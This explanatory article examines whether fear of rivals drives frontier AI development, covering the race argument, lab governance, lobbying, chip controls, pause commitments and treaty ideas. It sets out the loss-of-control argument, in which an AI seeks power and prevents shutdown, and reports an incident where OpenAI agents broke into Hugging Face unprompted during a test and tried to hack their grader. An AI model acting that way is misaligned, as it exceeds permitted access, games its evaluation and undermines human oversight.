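# Does fear of rivals drive the building of powerful AI, and could a treaty stop it?

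## What is the AI race argument, and what is a treaty meant to change?

The AI race argument is a justification for building a technology that its builders call dangerous. Those who use it claim that a rival would build the technology anyway and that the rival's success would be worse than their own, so they must get there first. American executives and politicians usually have China in mind, but AI companies also reason this way about one another. Supporters of a treaty want the rivals to hold back together, so that each has less reason to expect the others to build the technology anyway.

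### The technology and its builders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time, and the work of building them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most mental work, though definitions differ in what they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines it as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, since plenty of existing software has one or two of these but cannot replace a person. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds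 human ability at almost all mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better ones, which would do the research better still. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the two leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process began to speed up progress across the industry around the summer of 2026.

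Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. More compute makes AI systems more capable in a fairly regular way. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and only a handful of companies make those chips, which is why Aguirre wants governments to control AI by capping compute.

As of December 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the field. In September the technology writer Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the others would find it hard to catch them. Google DeepMind is closest behind, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI further back. Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Tencent, are also behind the American leaders; engineers at top Chinese laboratories put the gap at months or more, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The two governments involved are those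 of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Taiwan also matters because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States bars the sale of the best ones to China.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe and others do not

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it a little more widely, including cases where people gradually hand over control and cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them.

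Rendall and colleagues give roughly the following argument for how that could lead to human extinction. Developers train an AI system by rewarding its behaviour, but they mostly cannot see the reasons for that behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. A system could therefore behave well for years and still have goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, and very hard to reach once someone has switched the system off, so a capable system has reason to gather resources and power and to prevent people from switching it off. It could harm people without malice. Rendall and colleagues borrow a comparison from Stephen Hawking, who pointed out that the builders of a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants in the valley they flood. If the system were also far better than people at persuasion, hacking and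 designing viruses, people would probably lose a conflict with it.

Part of this became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. There were about 700 agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets and that they also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small. The episode is good evidence that current training can produce systems that break rules to score well, but much weaker evidence that such systems could defeat a determined human response.

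Nobody knows how to calculate the likelihood of the worst outcome. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power; the mean was 18.3%. Only about one in ten of the researchers contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of frontier companies are under-represented. One such employee, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods,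 everyone will die, according to a summary of their book in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Doubters dispute different steps. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI has produced striking mathematical results but does not think they show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss of control, enough to justify continued monitoring. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, though that was before the Hugging Face break-in. Others suppose that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at sound moral values by itself. Rendall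 and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute this, and that a system might recognise moral truths and still not act on them. Amodei thinks the size of the danger depends on how carefully companies build AI, so it matters a great deal who builds it, which is part of the race argument.

### The argument and the people who reject it

In 2023 a writer in Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* condensed the logic to one line: "AGI is inevitable, so the United States should be first." Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, gave a fuller version with two layers. If one company does not build powerful AI, he wrote, others will do so nearly as fast; and if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Taken apart, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

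1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever I do.
2. It is worse if my rival builds it first than if I do.
3. My holding back will not stop my rival.
4. So I should build it, and quickly.

Premise 2 needs the most support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace it to the belief that advanced AI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If AI brought only faster growth and better products, the loser of the race could catch up later and would have little to fear. They also point out that the argument recommends both avoiding anything that slows your own work and trying to slow your rival's. American demands for light regulation at home and strict chip controls abroad fit that pattern.

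Opponents of the claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway disagree about how close it is. Sceptics about the technology, such as Klainerman, doubt that it is close. Aguirre thinks it is very close but still "far from inevitable", because it takes enormous quantities of a product that few factories can make. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that emerging technologies follow money and that regulation changes where the money is. Amodei replies that the method is too simple and the potential reward too large for anyone to hold development back. Aguirre's argument is stronger as long as frontier work needs giant data centres, but that would change if much smaller facilities could produce the same results.

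Critics of premise 2 question what a country would gain by winning the race. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage may not be decisive, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow American ones closely, much as other states followed the United States to the atomic bomb. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a ruler who commanded a superintelligence would have no rebels to fear and so no reason to fill prison camps. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarian rule concerns how a state treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others. The last two objections would not much reassure a government that believes in the decisive advantage, since it would depend on the goodwill of whoever held that advantage.

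Loss of control is a more serious problem for the premise. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it first, even if one would otherwise be a worse winner than another. As Rendall and colleagues put it, the state that wins the race might hope to stand at the top of a new world hierarchy and find the AI there instead. The race argument is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is real but that their own side could manage it.

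Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct much of their criticism at premise 3. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to, and that what one side does affects what the other decides. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case an American race effort could create the competitor it was supposed to beat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more generally that informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

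One can also accept all three premises without accepting the conclusion, as Amodei now does. He proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, and he wants American companies to use part of their lead over China for safety work. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that the burden of safety rules is too small to decide the race. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, sees a flaw in the plan to get ahead first and slow down later. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

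### Two races, each an excuse for the other

Companies compete for customers, staff and investors' money. The largest market they could win is the work that people now do for pay, and Aguirre says firms hope to capture a significant fraction of world output, which is about $100 trillion a year. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times Australia. The rivals in this race are mostly other American companies.

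States compete for military and economic supremacy. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mint reported that a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States that same month.

Companies have found the contest between countries useful. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, traces their appeals to it back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier to the industry, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win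 the AI War". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has documented industry lobbyists using the same argument to seek a ten-year ban on state-level AI laws. The speakers may have been sincere, but a company's statements about China are poor evidence of what drives it, because it would have reason to make them whether or not it believed them.

Governments also use the argument to justify not regulating their companies. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed quick AI legislation in September 2026, saying the United States would then "lose the race to China". Commercial competition also intensifies the political race. American companies push the frontier forward while mainly trying to beat each other, and in Beijing the result looks like an American lead that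 China has to close. Mint found that those who build and regulate China's leading models would not slow down while America refined its own.

In the race between companies, a single national law can bind every company in a country at once, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it. Amodei himself wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. But there is no authority above the US and Chinese governments that could bind them both in the same way.

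### What a treaty would change

A treaty is meant to make each side's restraint depend on the other's. Each government would keep its companies below an agreed limit as long as the other did, and could resume if the other broke the agreement. The limit could be a halt, which would stop the development of more capable AI for a set time or until agreed conditions are met, or only pacing. Either would target premise 3, because a side that held back would no longer leave its rival free to continue. The treaty would not need to change premise 2. American officials could still believe that a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one, and Chinese officials the reverse, and both could sign out of self-interest, a possibility that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses. The treaty would have to cover more than the two leading countries, though. A halt would require coordination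 among all relevant companies and governments, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would also need verification, the means by which the parties check on one another, since a government that stopped while its rival secretly continued would have brought about the outcome it feared.

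## Who decides to build frontier AI, and what reasons do they give?

Private companies build frontier AI in the United States, so the decision to build it rests with capital owners, those whose money or voting shares determine whether it goes ahead. They include controlling founders, shareholders, large technology companies, and venture and state funds, though most of them have little say.

### Founders, boards and investors

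The prospectus that Anthropic had to publish in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, describes in detail who controls the company. For now, its seven co-founders, including Amodei, largely run it. They control Founder LLC, which holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9%. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and has to work through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

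OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control so that investors could put in money and earn a limited return, which for the first investors was up to 100 times what they had paid. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, but he soon returned. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, later sued OpenAI, asking the court to remove Altman and turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reported. Altman stayed in charge, and the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

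Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. At Alphabet and Meta, shares with extra votes have long kept the founders in control. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so their chief executives and boards decide.

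Outside investors often supply money without getting much control. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip company Nvidia up to $10 billion. Under the same deal, Anthropic would buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. Anthropic has a class of shares for such business partners that generally carries no votes. Investors can still refuse to provide more money, but Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Founders with this much protection cannot easily claim that their shareholders force them to race. But they have put themselves under financial pressure by committing to buy so much compute. Mowshowitz estimates these commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Anthropic's revenue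 in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the company can pay only if it keeps growing very fast or raises much more money.

### What the largest companies spend

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on larger companies for much of their compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending, or investment in long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, by the four biggest. All four now expect to spend more in 2026 than they or analysts expected in January.

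| Company | 2026 spending, as expected in January | As expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Only part of this money goes into frontier AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and many cloud customers use the machines for ordinary computing.

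Until recently the four companies could comfortably pay for all this from their earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. A year later it was $62 billion, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Shareholders did not seem eager for more spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after it released its results, and Amazon's by about 7%. Both companies had also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, so the spending was not the only cause. Both still plan to spend more in 2027.

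### Fear of another American company

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects unusually frank emails from OpenAI's founders about why they started it. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is most of the race argument, made half a year before OpenAI existed, about a rival that was an American company.

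Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, but Musk later did. On 22 February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was answering a question about salaries, and he told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to get the best researchers, so the fear had some effect on what they did. In November 2015 he had already insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that it would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

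OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind for years. In September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google, and in December 2018 he wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." That line appears unredacted in Tech Emails, a collection of court documents. A PC Gamer journalist who read every document in the case concluded that almost everyone involved in OpenAI was obsessed with Hassabis.

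These emails are better evidence than what the founders have said since they fell out, because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit. But they were still trying to persuade one another. Altman's first message was partly a pitch to Musk, who was very rich, and within a month Altman proposed him for the new laboratory's governing group. The published selection is not neutral either, because OpenAI released the first batch in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit, as Fortune (2024) reported, and most of the rest came out through the litigation. The founders may also have left their less presentable reasons out of their emails.

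Microsoft feared Google for more ordinary reasons. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, described them in an email to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, which later became a court exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). Scott had at first dismissed the AI laboratories' work as a contest in game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when Microsoft tried to copy BERT-large, one of Google's language models. Even with Google's design to work from, Microsoft took about six months, and Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. Scott wrote that he became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap in training. He said Google's search answers were improving and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good", while Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

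Nadella replied the same day, copying the finance chief, that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) wrote in Fortune that the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI. Scott's email is strong evidence of motive because he was telling his boss about a weakness that Microsoft had no reason to advertise. He doesn't discuss dictatorship or human extinction in the readable parts, but much of the email is blacked out, so he may have given other reasons too.

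American companies still worry about one another. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in its 2026 prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies have to warn investors about competitors in a prospectus, so some of this is routine. But having AI improve AI is the most dangerous part of the work, and the loss Anthropic describes to investors is commercial.

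### Fear of China

China comes up much less in the founders' emails. The clearest mention is from 21 July 2017, when Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about Beijing's plans for AI. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He proposed turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some later date, into a government project.

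Musk was afraid that China would steal OpenAI's work, which is different from fearing that China would build powerful AI first on its own. He also called it *another* reason. News from Beijing may have strengthened the case for a for-profit company, but the founders were already moving towards one. A week before Musk's email, Brockman had written that he and Sutskever doubted the nonprofit was still the right form. The day before the email, Sutskever had listed designing the for-profit structure among the coming tasks.

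By 2025 China had become central to the public argument. Early that year, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk interviewed Amodei. Amodei brought up a common objection to AI safety laws, that if America slows itself down China will jump ahead, and called it "absolutely correct". Since no law could bind China as it could his American competitors, he wanted to restrict China's access to chips. If that gave America a two-year lead, he said, the country could perhaps spend six months of it making its own systems safe.

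His reasons included gaining an advantage as well as avoiding defeat. He predicted that if the two countries were evenly matched, governments and companies in both would rationally keep pushing, because the technology had "so much economic value, so much military value".

The named rival changed from Google in the emails of 2015 to 2019 to China in Amodei's interview, but this does not show that the same people changed their minds. The emails come from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Amodei was speaking in public for Anthropic. There was also a new rival to fear. Amodei told Schneider that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. He also said he had long thought an American lead over China very important and was only now talking about it. That may be true, but there is no comparable set of private emails from Anthropic to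 check it against.

Which rival people name also depends on their audience. The venture investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington switch from wanting to regulate AI to wanting to beat the Chinese once he mentions China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Scott had nothing to gain from bringing up China with Nadella, who wanted to know about Google. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, the same year Musk was privately despairing about Google. Public and private arguments could thus be about different rivals at the same time, though in this case they came from different companies.

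### Profit

Executives can justify their AI spending to shareholders by citing the commercial opportunity, with little mention of rivals. In October 2025 Nadella said that Microsoft was investing more to meet the "massive opportunity ahead" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said that strong results had reinforced the company's conviction to spend what it took "to capture the AI opportunity" (Fortune, 2026). Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence to investors that quarter.

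These remarks have the opposite bias from speeches in Washington. Shareholders want to hear that spending will pay off, so an executive who mainly feared a competitor would have good reason to talk about opportunity instead. The 2019 exchange at Microsoft, for example, shows fear behind an investment that the company could just as easily have described as an opportunity.

An admission from inside OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because the people who made it had nothing to gain by making it up. In September 2017, during the argument over control and while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not pressed their worries about who would control AGI.

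In October 2022, Altman wrote to Musk that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. These facts make personal wealth a less complete explanation for their decisions, though they could still have an interest in their companies' success.

### Doing good and having influence

Builders of AI also say that it will do enormous good. In June 2015 Altman proposed that the new laboratory create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". In its prospectus, Anthropic states its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted the phrase 42 times in 318 pages. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and tells investors that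 it cannot assure them it will achieve its purpose.

The belief may well be sincere. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Keeping that promise would have been expensive, and people who wanted only money would have had little reason to make it. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival deserved the help, and its founders had already spent three years worrying about the rival most likely to get there first.

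They distrusted Google partly because they wanted the influence themselves. In 2017 Musk wanted to "unequivocally" have initial control of the for-profit company, though he expected his control to shrink quickly. According to DW, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had at first demanded a 90% stake, but Altman was then defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so the 2017 emails are more reliable. In them, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk he had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him, and that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals.

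Aguirre's own answer, which he gave Axios after the trial, was "It's power." This goes further than the evidence, because Musk's emails fit both a desire for control for its own sake and a fear of what others would do with it. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice, since a person who trusts only himself with a technology will try to control it either way.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's AI as offering "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Investors would probably read that as describing a very large market.

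### Would they build it without rivals?

Some critics think these people would build powerful AI even if nobody else were trying, because they expect to gain from it. Google is the best example. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 of the processors used to train AI. Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 and OpenAI had 600. If those estimates were roughly right, Google was investing heavily while it was far ahead of both. OpenAI's founders could say they were responding to Google, but whoever moved first needed a reason other than a rival's lead.

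The expected gains are also large enough to explain a great deal of investment without fear of rivals. An executive who expects AI to become a trillion-dollar business has reason to build data centres even without competition from China or Google. If a company would build anyway, its rivals don't excuse the decision to build, though it might still cite them to justify building faster.

There is better evidence that fear of rivals affects how fast companies build. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that it did not matter who won if everyone died. In the same email he proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Amodei's plan to use part of a lead for safety work implies that he would be more careful if he felt less pressure. Many leaders who take the danger seriously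 would probably accept a delay of a year or two for testing if their competitors had to wait too, but few want to give up the technology permanently.

Fear of rivals and the desire for gain can't be fully separated, because in a competitive market much of the gain goes to whoever is ahead. Even Jassy, who spoke to investors about opportunity, said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He did not say who had set the faster pace, but a company with no competitors could have chosen the slower one.

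## Does what companies do fit the claim that rivals force them?

A company that built dangerous AI only because it feared its rivals would behave differently from one that mainly wanted the gains. It would welcome a rule that bound everybody, because that would remove the threat. It would refuse to help the rival it feared, even if that meant losing sales, and it would slow down once it had a comfortable lead. A company that mainly wanted the gains would fight rules that limited its business, sell to the rival if the price was good, and use a lead to get further ahead.

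These tests are hard to interpret because it matters which rival a company fears. A company that fears Chinese rivals can oppose an American law without hypocrisy, since those rivals would not have to obey it, but a company that fears Google cannot, since the law would also bind Google. Most companies probably have both motives, in which case their conduct can only show which is stronger when the two conflict.

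### China as a lobbying argument

The most detailed account of how technology companies have used the race with China in Washington is Transformer's 2026 investigation, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its reporter and three co-authors. They date American fears to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2016, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square as a publicity stunt to win favour with the Chinese government. In 2018, after a scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors.

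Opponents used the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that might help China get ahead.

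OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including in every policy proposal. It wanted the government to speed up data centre construction, use more AI itself and loosen copyright restrictions on training data, and it gave beating China as the reason for each. OpenAI would have gained from all three even if China had no AI industry.

Altman had made a similar appeal in 2017. According to the New Yorker, as retold by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's founders hardly mention China as a competitor in their published emails from that year, though Altman may have had information that isn't in those emails.

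Transformer accepts that some of the speakers believe what they say. But nearly everything these companies asked for while citing China would also have saved or earned them money, and people acting from fear alone would sometimes ask for something that hurt them. Defence suppliers that warned about China also won large contracts, including a $249 million Defense Department deal for Scale AI in 2022 and contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir.

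Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that also pays for the journalism centre where the reporter works. Such a funder might welcome an article that makes opponents of AI regulation look bad. But the foundation also has ties to the other side of the story. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025, and it funded two of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's policy of keeping advanced chips from China. Most of the article's evidence is public statements that anyone can check. The exception is the story about Altman and the intelligence officials, which deserves more caution.

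### Chips for the rival

Refusing to help a rival costs a company money, so it is better evidence that the company fears the rival than speeches are. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". But Nvidia earns its money from chips and does not need to be first to superintelligence, so its conduct is poor evidence about the companies that are trying to be. The Information Technology Industry Council provides better evidence because it represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, among others. Transformer reports that this trade group has also pushed back against stronger controls. Meta paid for advertisements about the danger of losing to China while its trade group resisted measures meant to hold China back. A trade group does not speak for every member on every point, but Meta could have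 objected.

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defended selling American chips to China by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on them than for China to have a reason to make its own. That makes sense if AI is a market in which America wants the largest share, but much less sense to someone who thinks that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate the world for good. Companies that want to sell advanced chips to China either do not believe this strongest form of the race argument or care more about the sales.

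Anthropic has lobbied in the opposite direction. Amodei wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to The Indian Express. A company that feared China would behave this way. But Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses no sales to the controls. The controls also hold back Chinese companies that compete with it, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out.

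### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level and it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

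Anthropic gave its main reason for the change in the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The old policy required Anthropic to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other companies did. But Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what all the companies do. If one paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a "collective action problem". One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

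This is the best evidence so far that fear of rivals changes what a company does, since Anthropic gave up a promise that had helped its reputation. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a choice it expected to face, and no competitor had forced it to drop the promise.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. The company had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

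Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic would have faced this problem even without competitors, and its old policy would have required it to stop if it could not secure its model. Competition explains only why Anthropic thought stopping would do no good.

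In the February version, Anthropic still promised to delay development in two cases. If it had a highly capable model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make that argument about its own models, it would delay until it matched them. These are the promises a company driven by fear of rivals would make, but they may not bind Anthropic often. It decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it warned that it would often lack the information to tell. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and with competitors that close, clear evidence of a safe lead would be rare.

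By June 2026 Anthropic's research institute had gone a little further, writing that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead contrasts this with 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every company to stop training its largest models for six months. No company did, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

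OpenAI has since stopped without that confidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 forced the company to pause model training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. In late September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic and Google were close competitors at the time, so a company can stop despite competition. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing accident, when carrying on would also have hurt it, and it soon resumed. Rivals may influence how long a company is willing to stop more than whether it stops.

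### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. In the first step of his plan, which concerns trust between companies, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with desks, badges and laptops like its staff's. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, examine its finished models and how it trained them, and report incidents. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as one possible evaluator, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever others did.

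In Amodei's second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Other companies would have to take part, and governments would have to help where the law is an obstacle. The third step is to try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

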